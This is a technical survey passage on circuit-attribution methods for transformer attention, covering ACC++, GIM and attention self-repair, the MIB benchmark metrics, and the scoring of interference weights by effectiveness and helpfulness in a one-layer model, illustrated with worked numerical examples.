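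Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The search first removes the candidate that holds back "Mary", which lowers the probability of "Sally" to 0.721. It then removes the next candidate in the original ranking, the one that holds back "John", which lowers the probability to 0.576. This is still above the threshold, so the search also removes the third candidate, the one that raises "Sally". Removing only the first and third would have been enough, because it lowers the probability to 0.488. Once "Mary" is a serious competitor, raising "Sally" matters more than holding back "John", so recomputing the attributions after the first removal would have ranked the third candidate above the second.

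A list that is longer than necessary is still a valid counterfactual, since removing everything on it lowers the attention, but some items on it may be unnecessary. The shortest list also isn't always unique. In the same example, removing the candidates for "John" and "Sally" would also be enough, which gives a different explanation of the same attention probability.

### The choice of threshold

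Franco and colleagues set the threshold at a multiple of 1/n, the probability each of n source positions would receive if attention were even. The multiple is between 1.5 and 2.5. They chose this range by plotting all the attention probabilities in a model, each multiplied by n. In every model they examined, the curve bent within that range, separating a large group of nearly even probabilities from a long tail of concentrated ones. They used a multiple of 2.5 for the English indirect-object prompts and 1.5 for a version in several languages.

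A lower constant gives larger circuits, because the search has to remove more before it stops. The threshold also affects how large a head's explanation looks. With 15 sources and a constant of 2.5, the threshold is about 0.167. If only the chosen source's score changes, a head that gives that source an attention weight of 0.2 crosses the threshold when the score falls by 0.22, while a head that gives it 0.99 crosses only when the score falls by 6.2. The first head's explanation might contain one signal and the second's a dozen, even if both heads respond to similar information.

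At the first two positions of a text, a constant of 2.5 puts the threshold above 1, so no attention probability there can exceed it. This is probably harmless for the indirect-object task, where the relevant attention comes later. In very long texts, the threshold could be too low. With 10,000 sources, an attention probability of 0.0003 would count as concentrated, although a source with so little attention usually contributes almost nothing to the output. Franco and colleagues say they don't know how the rule performs in other settings and leave a more principled one to future work.

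### Smaller circuits than ACC

The original ACC identified directions and components separately and used a linear stand-in for attention, calculated from the scores before the softmax. Franco and colleagues argue that this let in components that didn't affect the head's attention. On the indirect-object task, ACC++ produced much smaller circuits on average:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
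|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

The reduction varies by model and task. Circuits in Gemma-2 2B lost 87% of their nodes and 97% of their edges, but those in Pythia-160M lost only 38% of their nodes, below the 50% to 90% that the paper's introduction gives for components in general. The largest reduction was on the task of choosing a gendered pronoun, where the average Gemma circuit shrank from 121 nodes to eight.

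At least two changes in ACC++ could explain these reductions. It follows removals through the softmax, which accounts for the competition between sources that the linear stand-in ignores. It also pairs each component with each direction, so it can remove one direction of a component's output and leave the others in place. This would make the explanations more precise even with the old measure of attention. Franco and colleagues compare only the complete methods, in both the main text and the appendices. They do not report testing the new candidates with the linear stand-in or the old candidates with the softmax. Their results therefore support ACC++ as a whole but do not show how much of the improvement comes from following removals through the softmax.

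The evidence that the smaller circuits are good enough is also mixed. They meet the attention threshold, but ACC++ uses that threshold to decide when to stop. A more independent check compares them with reference circuits from earlier research. On this check, ACC++ did about as well as ACC and was broadly consistent with patching-based methods. Smaller circuits of similar quality are an improvement, but agreement with earlier circuits can't show that the additional detail about directions is correct.

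Interventions on the whole model provide better evidence of that. When Franco and colleagues removed or strengthened signals that ACC++ had selected, performance on the indirect-object task changed substantially, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. The selected signals were a small part of the residual stream, whose direction hardly changed (the cosine similarity before and after was close to 0.99), so the change in performance probably didn't come from pushing the model into a very unusual state. These tests show that the signals matter to the answer, but not that a linear measure would have chosen worse ones.

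### Interpreting the signals

Most of the signals in these circuits use only one singular direction, which makes it easier to look for a short description of what each represents. Franco and colleagues collected every signal from the circuits for 100 indirect-object prompts, which gave between 13,000 and 23,000 signals per model. For each signal, they found the 40 passages of ordinary text where it was strongest and had a language model describe what the marked tokens had in common. A second language model then saw 20 of those passages mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description.

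Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the strong passages significantly more often than the random ones, after correcting for the large number of tests. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is fairly low. The judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% in the three models, where guessing would give 50%. Features from sparse autoencoders reached 76% in an earlier study. They say they meant their measure to separate signal from noise, and that it doesn't fully capture how good a description is.

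These percentages also can't show whether the softmax step was worthwhile. Franco and colleagues find the strongest passages by multiplying the destination's component along one direction by the source's component along the matching one. This product approximates the signal's contribution to the attention score but doesn't account for competing positions. A signal could therefore have a clear description and still make little difference to attention in most of the passages used to describe it.

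The descriptions are more useful for comparing circuits. Franco and colleagues traced prompts from a set of 3,000 in which they varied the wording and the order of the two names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly", the correct name, that the language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. This signal causes a later head, which copies names to the output, to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, it can't be the second item, and the same head relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

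The head's QK matrix is identical in both cases, but different directions determine where it attends. In Pythia-160M, by contrast, circuits group by wording and hardly at all by the order of the names. mGPT, a multilingual model, uses largely the same heads and MLPs for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between these components are specific to one language. A ranking of whole heads would miss these differences. Language models generated the descriptions, which Franco and colleagues regard as suggestive.

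### Attention and what it carries

ACC++ explains a head's attention but doesn't trace back through the MLPs that supply some of the signals. If an MLP writes the signal that makes a head attend to "Kelly", the circuit includes the MLP but doesn't show what led it to write that signal. MLPs often appear in these circuits. In one GPT-2 example, five of them mark the correct name as a proper noun.

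ACC++ also measures every removal by the change in an attention probability, regardless of what the sources carry. If the scores stayed the same, it would give the contribution of 2 to the score of "Sally" the same attribution whatever the other positions carried, even though removing that contribution can lower, raise or not change the "Sally" logit. The query-key correction in AtP* distinguishes these cases because it multiplies the change in attention by the difference between g_k and g_rest.

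Franco and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting from heads that directly affect the answer, so they don't trace attention that has no connection to it. But a head can contribute to the answer through one source without depending on that particular source. If the word it copies appears at several positions, removing the reasons for attending to one of them moves attention to the others. ACC++ would then record a large effect on attention, even though the output would barely change.

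## The case for removing redundant positions together

Suppose a text contains "Sally" twice and a head copies the name by attending equally to both places. If one occurrence loses attention, most of that attention shifts to the other, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters, even though the head needs at least one to copy the name. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this effect attention self-repair. They argue that attributions should estimate the effect of removing such contributions together, and propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to do this.

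### Attention self-repair

In the smallest example, three sources have attention probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. If an experimenter ablates either of the first two scores, the softmax moves its attention to the other and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if the experimenter ablates both.

Edin and colleagues compare this to the "firing squad", an example from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. The prisoner would still die if only one soldier held fire, so testing the soldiers one at a time would suggest that neither caused the death.

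Recomputing the softmax exactly, as AtP* does, corrects for saturation, where the gradient is small but the removal has a large effect. It doesn't help with self-repair, because there the removal itself has a small effect. The output changes by the change in A_k times (v_k − v_rest), and v_rest is close to v_k because it comes mostly from the other occurrence. The computed effect of a single removal is therefore correct, but misleading about what the head relies on.

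### Proposition 3.1

Edin and colleagues prove that gradients have the same problem. Let z be a logit and let g_k be its derivative with respect to the attention probability of source k, so that g_k measures how much extra attention to that source would raise the logit. The derivative of z with respect to the attention score of source j is then

∂z/∂s_j = A_j Σ_{k≠j} A_k (g_j − g_k)

This is the earlier derivative, A_j(g_j − g_mean), written as a sum of comparisons between source j and each competitor. A competitor contributes little to the sum if it receives little attention or if its effect on the logit is similar to source j's.

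Now choose a small threshold ε and call a source significant if its attention probability is above ε and negligible otherwise. The proposition assumes that g is the same for all significant sources. Under that assumption, every significant source j satisfies

|∂z/∂s_j| ≤ ε A_j Σ_{negligible k} |g_j − g_k|

If all the sources that receive noticeable attention would affect the logit equally, a slight change to any one of their scores barely moves the logit, even if g_j is large. This is because comparisons between these sources are zero by assumption, and each remaining comparison has a factor A_k of at most ε.

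The assumption is weaker than requiring the vectors to be identical, since two vectors can differ without affecting z. It also holds trivially when only one source is significant, and the proposition then describes ordinary saturation.

The bound is useful only if the total attention on the negligible sources is also negligible. Suppose two occurrences of "Sally" have attention probabilities of 0.3 each, and fifty other tokens have 0.008 each. With ε = 0.01, the assumption can hold, but the fifty tokens together have 0.4 of the attention. If g is 5 for "Sally" and 0 for the rest, the derivative for one occurrence is 0.6, which is not close to zero, and the bound is 0.75.

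### Compensation outside the softmax

Researchers had already used "self-repair" more broadly, for any case where the rest of a model makes up for a component that an experimenter has removed. One cause is layer normalisation. Removing a component's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda describe this effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They ablated single attention heads across several model families and sizes and found that self-repair is widespread but imperfect. Its strength varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes overcorrected.

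Backup heads are another source of redundancy. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name on the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the margin between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) finds that scoring these heads in isolation ranks the backups above the name movers, with effects of 0.74 and 0.14. Holding components further downstream at their original values, so that they can't compensate, reverses the ranking, with effects of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

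Self-repair inside one softmax is easier to study than self-repair by backup heads. A single run of the model gives the scores and vectors of all the competing positions, so a researcher can calculate what the head would write if any set of them were removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup head, however, can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. They therefore remove the primary heads first, then look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect than it did before. This measure ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score they tested that uses only the intact model.

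### Three changes to backpropagation

GIM builds on edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to the connections between components. GIM changes only how the backward pass computes the gradient, so it takes about as much compute as edge attribution patching. It still multiplies that gradient by the difference in a component's output between two prompts, so a backup component whose output is the same on both prompts gets a score of zero.

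GIM uses a temperature-adjusted softmax gradient to address attention self-repair. During the backward pass, it divides all the attention scores by a temperature T, recomputes the softmax, and uses the new probabilities in the derivative. Edin and colleagues use T = 2. This flattens the attention pattern, so sources that had little attention count for more, and some of them probably carry different content. For example, if two occurrences of "Sally" have scores of 6 and a third token has a score of 0, with g equal to 5, 5 and 0, the ordinary derivative for one occurrence is about 0.003. The flattened probabilities give 0.059, or half that if the derivative includes the factor 1/T. If every source had the same g, the derivative would still be zero, which is correct because no change in attention could then affect the logit.

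Edin and colleagues developed this change by trial and error, keeping techniques that approximated joint ablation well and gave faithful explanations. The change isn't specific to self-repair. In a saturated head with one source scoring 6 and another scoring 0, it also increases A(1 − A) from about 0.0025 to 0.045, so any improvement could come from saturated heads that have no redundant sources.

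A second adjustment freezes layer normalisation by treating the number it divides by as a constant in the backward pass. A component's score then excludes the compensation that rescaling would provide.

GIM's remaining adjustment halves the gradient at the product of queries and keys, at the product of attention probabilities and values, and at the gate inside each MLP. Queries and keys both depend on the residual stream, and the product rule gives the residual stream full credit through each of them. Suppose a single number X = 3 becomes a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to zero removes 180, but X times the gradient is 360. Edin and colleagues concede that halving is crude, because one component may feed the query much more than the key, and a component that affects only the query gets half the credit it deserves.

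### Relevance propagation

Two of these changes come from earlier relevance propagation methods. These methods start with the logit and pass shares of it backwards through the network, using a different rule for each kind of operation. TransformerLRP, from 2022, treats both layer normalisation and the attention probabilities as constants. Because it never differentiates the softmax, it avoids attention self-repair and is a fixed-pattern attribution, like the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

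Like those graphs, it gives queries and keys no credit for where a head attends. Edin and colleagues reject it because it may discard crucial information. They instead keep the gradient through the softmax and modify it with the temperature adjustment.

AttnLRP (2024) introduced the division of gradients at products that GIM adopts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) presents RelP, a variant from the same family, and reports that it works well for connections between whole heads and MLPs and for finer-grained features.

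### Counting self-repair in language models

To find real cases, Edin and colleagues looked at each softmax a model computes, meaning one head at one destination. They kept a softmax if it passed three tests:

- At least one source is in the top 1% for importance, measured as g_k × A_k.
- At least two sources have attention probabilities above 0.01.
- The values of g for those sources are nearly equal, with a standard deviation below 10% of their mean.

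Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately.

The count shows that self-repair happens, but it's hard to tell how common it is. Llama-3.2 1B has 512 heads, so on a text of 336 tokens, the average length in one of the datasets, it computes about 170,000 softmaxes. Even 1,200 would be less than 1% of these, though the share could be much higher among softmaxes that matter to the prediction. Edin and colleagues say they use the thresholds only to produce examples for plotting. As printed, the third test would also accept sources with very different values of g if their mean is negative, which would inflate the count unless the code handles that case separately.

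The comparison of joint and separate ablations is also less independent than it looks, because the third test selects softmaxes that nearly satisfy the assumption of Proposition 3.1, where the mathematics predicts small individual effects. The temperature-adjusted gradient tracked the joint effect of the two ablations better than the ordinary gradient did. This result is more informative, and it supports the claim that the adjustment approximates joint removal, at least for pairs of scores in the selected cases.

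### Results on the benchmark

The main test of GIM as a whole is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods on shared tasks and models. Its circuit localisation track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark then keeps the top-ranked ones and replaces the rest with their values from another prompt. The resulting circuit has a faithfulness of 1 if the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers matches that of the full model, and 0 if the circuit does no better than replacing every connection.

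CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG, 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching and 0.27 for a random ranking. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). GIM had the highest score on ten of the eleven combinations of model and task. On the remaining one, which used GPT-2 small, exact patching of each connection scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24.

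CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures the area between the same curve and 1, so lower is better. GIM and EAP-IG both scored 0.07.

A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly, on average, than the full model. They can do this by leaving out components that push against the right answer, so CPR rewards a method for getting signs right. For CMD, Edin and colleagues follow the benchmark's practice of ranking connections by absolute value, which ignores signs, and they suggest that this explains the different results. They also object that CMD penalises a method for including strong negative components that the method has correctly identified. But if the aim is a circuit that behaves like the model, a circuit with twice the model's logit gap also fails to meet it.

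Self-repair could plausibly cause sign errors. In the example with scores of 6, 6 and 0, suppose the two occurrences of "Sally" have slightly different effects, so that g is 4.9, 5.1 and 0. The ordinary derivative for the first occurrence is about −0.047, because raising its score takes attention from the second, which has a slightly larger effect. With T = 2, the result is positive, about 0.010. The softmax correction might therefore have produced the gain in CPR, but so might the other two changes.

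### Removing one change at a time

Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately, but on another task, because the benchmark takes longer to run. The task was to rank the tokens of an input by their importance to a yes-or-no answer. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes as the experimenter replaces the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency does the same for the lowest-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Averaging their results over five models and six datasets gives:

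| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the temperature change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen layer normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without division at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Dropping the temperature change usually worsens the results far less than dropping either of the others. There are exceptions, such as Qwen-2.5 3B on a hate-speech dataset, where comprehensiveness falls from 0.63 to 0.50 and sufficiency worsens from 0.51 to 0.91. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, dropping it improves comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets.

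The changes have a similar effect on edge attribution patching. Without them, its average comprehensiveness on the same models and datasets is 0.38. Adding only the temperature change gives 0.37, while adding the other two together gives the 0.66 in the table. The exact temperature may not matter much either. For Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.60 with no adjustment (T = 1), 0.62 at T = 2 and 0.60 at T = 100.

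Edin and colleagues expect these findings to carry over to the benchmark because both tasks use the same gradients. If the findings do carry over, most of the gain in CPR comes from the two changes that earlier researchers had already proposed. Otherwise, we don't know how much the temperature change contributed to the benchmark result. Either way, the benchmark result is weak evidence that attention self-repair is a major source of attribution error.

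### Newer benchmark entries

Corti, the company where several of GIM's developers work, announced that GIM had topped the benchmark's public leaderboard. Another method has since taken first place. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report a CPR of 5.6 on the secret test set for their method, MAttr, and 1.95 for the runner-up. They also tuned and re-ran GIM and AttnLRP on the public test set, where MAttr significantly outperformed every method they compared it with.

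MAttr learns a ranking of components without modifying the softmax gradient. At each training step it picks a random number of components to keep, partly or wholly replaces the rest with their values from another prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the model still gives the right answer. Because it changes many components together, it is less likely to miss redundant ones that compensate for each other. Its success suggests that estimating joint effects is worthwhile, though it also differs from gradient methods in other ways, most obviously in being trained for the task.

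Arora and colleagues also compared how the methods rank whole heads and MLPs. The rankings from MAttr and the weaker gradient methods differed clearly for MLPs but not for attention heads. If softmax errors were the main weakness of those gradient methods, one would expect the head rankings to differ too. This comparison doesn't cover individual connections into queries and keys, where attention self-repair would have its most direct effect.

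Arora and colleagues point out two problems with CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide low ones at others, and large circuits dominate the area under the curve. Circuits containing at least half the model take up half of the size range, and a random ranking scores about 0.25 there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of MAttr's lead in CPR comes from faithfulness values above the full model's. On CMD, MAttr's released circuits average about 0.92 over twelve combinations of model and task, compared with about 0.24 for JuntaLearner, the method Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed.

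JuntaLearner also scores sets of components together. It trains on large sets first and then smaller ones, which worked better than training on single components throughout. But it had only a small advantage over exact single-head patching, which ranks heads by their individual effects. With one configuration per model, removing the heads JuntaLearner ranked highest did 0.65 times as much damage as replacing all the heads, compared with 0.64 for single-head patching. Both figures are averages over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits. None of these comparisons isolates self-repair within a single softmax.

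### When joint removal is the right question

Edin and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of joint removal only when a change to the model would alter several interacting attention scores, and the effect of individual removal otherwise. GIM assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores, an assumption the researchers call naive and expect to fail for some inputs and models.

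Whether the joint or the individual effect is relevant for the two occurrences of "Sally" depends on what the researcher removes. Deleting the QK virtual weight between "Aunt" and "Sally" lowers both attention scores, so the joint effect is relevant. If an earlier head has marked only the first "Sally" as the word after "Aunt", deleting that mark lowers only the first score, and the small individual effect correctly predicts what the model will do.

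In a deep model, it may be hard to know which case applies, because a change in an early layer can reach a later head's scores by many paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Edin and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate which scores a given change would affect. In a one-layer model, no estimate is needed, because a researcher can subtract a weight's contribution at every position where it acts and apply the softmax once.

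## The case for measuring each weight over the training data

Removing a virtual weight throughout a large and varied body of text shows its average effect on the model's predictions. The average counts each set of competitors as often as it occurs. Turner, Wu and Batson take this approach in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They keep the full list of virtual weights, which is the same for every text, and use the training data to decide which entries matter. Their method depends on data, as Shlegeris recommended, but it draws on the whole training distribution instead of the narrow samples that Olah distrusts.

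### Interference weights

The list needs sorting because some of its largest entries do nothing useful. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and unrelated features get a nonzero virtual weight between them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal and preliminary note, studies these interference weights in small artificial networks.

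Suppose a network has to copy the activations of three features through a space of only two dimensions. The best it can do is space their directions 120 degrees apart. Each direction then has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the other two, so the table of virtual weights contains six entries of −0.5, which are interference weights that copying doesn't require. If only the first feature is active, at 1, the other two outputs receive −0.5, and an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the error. If the first two features are both active at 1, each of their outputs is 0.5 instead of 1. Whether an interference weight does harm therefore depends on which features occur together.

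Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. In the first, each observed weight is the sum of an ideal weight and a remainder, and the remainder is the interference. In the second, a weight is interference if removing the whole weight does not increase the model's loss. Turner and colleagues use the second.

Discarding small weights doesn't reliably remove interference, because real and interference weights can be the same size. The two overlap in a more complex toy network that Olah and colleagues built, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same overlap for a feature in an earlier one-layer language model. QK tables are more complicated because two features must occur together, in the right order, to affect an attention score. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* suggests that a model might save space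 by placing query and key directions close to each other if they never occur together. The largest entry in a QK table could then belong to a pair that never affects attention in any real text.

### Scoring connections by co-activation

One inexpensive check is whether the two ends of a connection are ever active together. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that when transcoders replace the MLPs, a direct connection's contribution depends on the text only through the source feature's activation, so it is easy to average over many texts. The average is the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

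ERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i · 1(a_j > 0)]

V_ij is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, a_i and a_j are the activations, and E is the average over the data. The term 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 when feature j is active and 0 otherwise. The researchers who developed attribution graphs adopted this score and added a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more weight to cases where the target is strongly active:

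TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

If two features have a virtual weight of 5 but are never active together, both scores are zero. This removes many connections, since the same team had found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused across millions of tokens. But it can also remove connections that matter, because a strong negative weight may keep its target inactive whenever the source is active, and both scores are then zero.

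ERA and TWERA also measure only the effect on the target feature, so they can't show whether that feature changes the prediction. They cover direct connections through the residual stream but not those that pass through attention heads. A QK weight has no target feature, because it adds to an attention score.

### Six families of virtual weights

Turner and colleagues wanted a score that works for every kind of connection. Their one-layer model has no normalisation or biases, so each path between tokens, positions, features and logits is a fixed product of matrices. In the table, "input" means a token or a position.

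| Family | What each weight does | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | Adds directly to a logit | 21.0 |
| Inputs to features | Adds directly to a transcoder feature | 21.0 |
| Features to logits | Adds to a logit when the feature is active | 16.8 |
| Inputs to logits, through OV | Adds to a logit when a head attends to the input | 83.9 |
| Inputs to features, through OV | Adds to a feature when a head attends to the input | 83.9 |
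| QK | Adds to an attention score | 104.9 |

These weights, together with the correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the original model's output exactly. The correction doesn't belong to any single weight, so Turner and colleagues leave it in place and don't score it.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. Let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits on one token of text, and p the model's output probabilities there. Then

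effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Var_p(a) = Σ_j p_j a_j² − (Σ_j p_j a_j)²

The variance is zero if the weight adds the same amount to every logit, as it should be. The formula estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The scores are in nats, the same units as the loss, so they can be compared across families.

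If a weight w adds to a single logit j, the amount is s·w, where s is the activation of its source. The formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

The factor p_j(1 − p_j) has the same form as the derivative of an attention probability, for the same reason. A weight that adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.001 scores about 0.012, while one that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.42. The exact divergences are about 0.004 and 0.30, so both estimates are too high, but they rank the two weights correctly.

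Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. It is negative for a harmful weight, because the model does better without it. For a weight that adds to one logit, the calculation is exact. Removing s·w multiplies the denominator of the output softmax by

r = 1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))

This is the same formula as the one for removing a contribution to an attention score, with the output probability in place of the attention probability. The loss changes by s·w + log r if token j comes next, and by log r if any other token does.

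Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token that ends up with a probability of 0.3. Without the weight, the loss rises by 1.70 when that token comes next and falls by 0.30 when it doesn't. So the weight helps on average if the token comes next more than about 15% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others in this way, so it takes a lot of text to find out even whether a weight helps or hurts on average.

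### Scoring a QK weight

Suppose a QK weight adds w to the score of source k, which has an attention probability of A_k. Removing it changes the logits through the OV circuit by

α (v_k − v_mean), where α = (r − 1)/r

The ratio r is the same as above, with A_k in place of p_j and w in place of s·w. Both v_k and v_mean are measured by their effects on the logits. For "Sally", with an attention probability of 0.6 and w = 2, α is about −1.08. If the other positions contribute nothing to the "Sally" logit, v_k − v_mean is 2 and the logit falls by 2.16, as before.

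The shift in attention also changes the input to the MLP. Turner and colleagues calculate this change in the same way, multiplying α by the difference between the attended token's effect on each feature and the head's average effect on it. They then pass the result through the active features to the logits. The total change in the logits replaces *a* in the formula for effectiveness.

The score is therefore low if the source carries much the same as the head's average, or if the weight only changes the logits of tokens that are very unlikely to come next. Ignoring the MLP, the fall of 2.16 contributes 0.58 if the model gives "Sally" a probability of 0.5, but only 0.023 if that probability is 0.99.

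Effectiveness squares each change, so a weight that lowers a logit in some texts and raises it in others still gets a high score. Helpfulness keeps the sign, so the same weight could average close to zero. A low helpfulness score can therefore mean either that a QK weight never matters or that its effects on the loss cancel across texts.

The effectiveness formula for QK weights relies on several approximations, one of which is to treat repeated tokens as independent. Suppose "Sally" occurs twice, with an attention probability of 0.3 each time, and the other positions contribute nothing to the logit. Removing w = 2 from either occurrence alone lowers the logit by 0.70, but removing it from both lowers the logit by 2.16. Adding the squares of the two separate effects gives 0.98, while the square of the joint effect is 4.65, so the estimate is nearly five times too small. Attention self-repair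 causes this error, which makes weights on frequently repeated words look less effective than they are.

The formula also assumes that shifting attention never switches a feature on or off. For weights that add directly to features, Turner and colleagues account for such switches by reapplying the feature's activation threshold after removing the weight. The QK formula also omits the covariances between features, and between the path through the features and the path straight to the logits. If a shift in attention makes one feature add 2 to a logit and another subtract 2, the prediction stays the same, but the formula counts both changes. Measuring helpfulness by deleting the weight and rerunning the model avoids all these approximations.

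### Competition in the output softmax

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, which appears in the capitalised titles of scientific papers. After "IN", it correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the logits is for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

Turner and colleagues split the prediction into a direct path from the current token and position, a path through the attention heads, and a path through the MLP. The direct path makes its largest contribution to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION", but "E" is the only continuation to which all three contribute fairly strongly. If the paths added 4, 3 and 4 to the logit of "E", for instance, and 6, −2 and −1 to that of " Mrs", the logit of "E" would be 8 higher, making "E" about 3,000 times as likely.

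The same thing happens to "utions". The weight from "IN" raises its logit, but the other paths lower it so much that the token gets almost no probability. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". It is also always harmful. Because "utions" never comes next, removing the weight always changes the loss by log r, which is negative for a positive weight.

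Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case endings. The top few weights are in largely the same order when sorted by helpfulness. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so the example doesn't depend on a transcoder having found the right features.

An ineffective weight may still matter on unusual text. If a prompt led the other paths to favour "utions" too, the weight from "IN" would add to a logit that already had a real chance of winning. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore these weights for the most part, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

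Large weights are sometimes informative. One feature in the model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights point to the Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting the feature's weights by effectiveness rather than size hardly changes their order. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that many of the strongest connections between features in larger models correspond to meaningful relationships. In one example, two strong connections found from the weights also appeared in the attribution graph for a prompt.

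Sorting by effectiveness doesn't always remove harmful weights from the top of the list either. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down the list, but the high-scoring weights still include both helpful and harmful ones.

### Inputs that cancel

Another feature is strongly active only on newlines, especially in repeated declarations in Java or C# code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. The weight from the newline token is small, and the feature's strongest negative weights come from other kinds of whitespace.

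The position weights matter little because position reaches the feature by two routes that largely offset each other. One is direct, and the other passes through the attention heads, which carry information about the positions they attend to. Across 271 passages, when one of these inputs rose by 1, the other fell by about 1 on average. Their sum was nearly constant, and it supplied at most about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

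The remaining input comes from the heads' attention to tokens such as "public" and ");", which indicate code. Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this input, but the feature needs more of it to activate on other whitespace because the weights from those tokens are negative. For example, suppose the feature needs a total of 4 to activate and attention supplies 5. A newline weight of 0.2 brings the total to 5.2, so the feature is active, while a whitespace weight of −3 brings it down to 2, so the feature is inactive.

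The effectiveness scores suggest this explanation, since the whitespace and newline weights rank above the position weights. However, the scores don't reveal the cancellation itself, because removing a single position weight leaves its counterpart in place. Turner and colleagues found the cancellation by plotting the two inputs against each other. The position weights may score low partly because each position occurs only once in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which keeps each weight's average effect small.

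### How many weights the model needs

To test effectiveness on the model as a whole, Turner and colleagues removed weights from the least effective upwards and measured the loss on text that they hadn't used for scoring:

| Share of weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.011 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average (using the geometric mean), and a rise of 0.070 means about 7% less. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage at every level. But with only 1% of the weights left, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance was much worse.

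This success with removing weights doesn't mean that all the removed weights were interference. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens. They found that 47.6% were helpful on average, about 40% were harmful, and the rest had no effect. Many of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but the clearly helpful weights alone make up tens of percent of the sample, which means tens of millions of weights in the full model.

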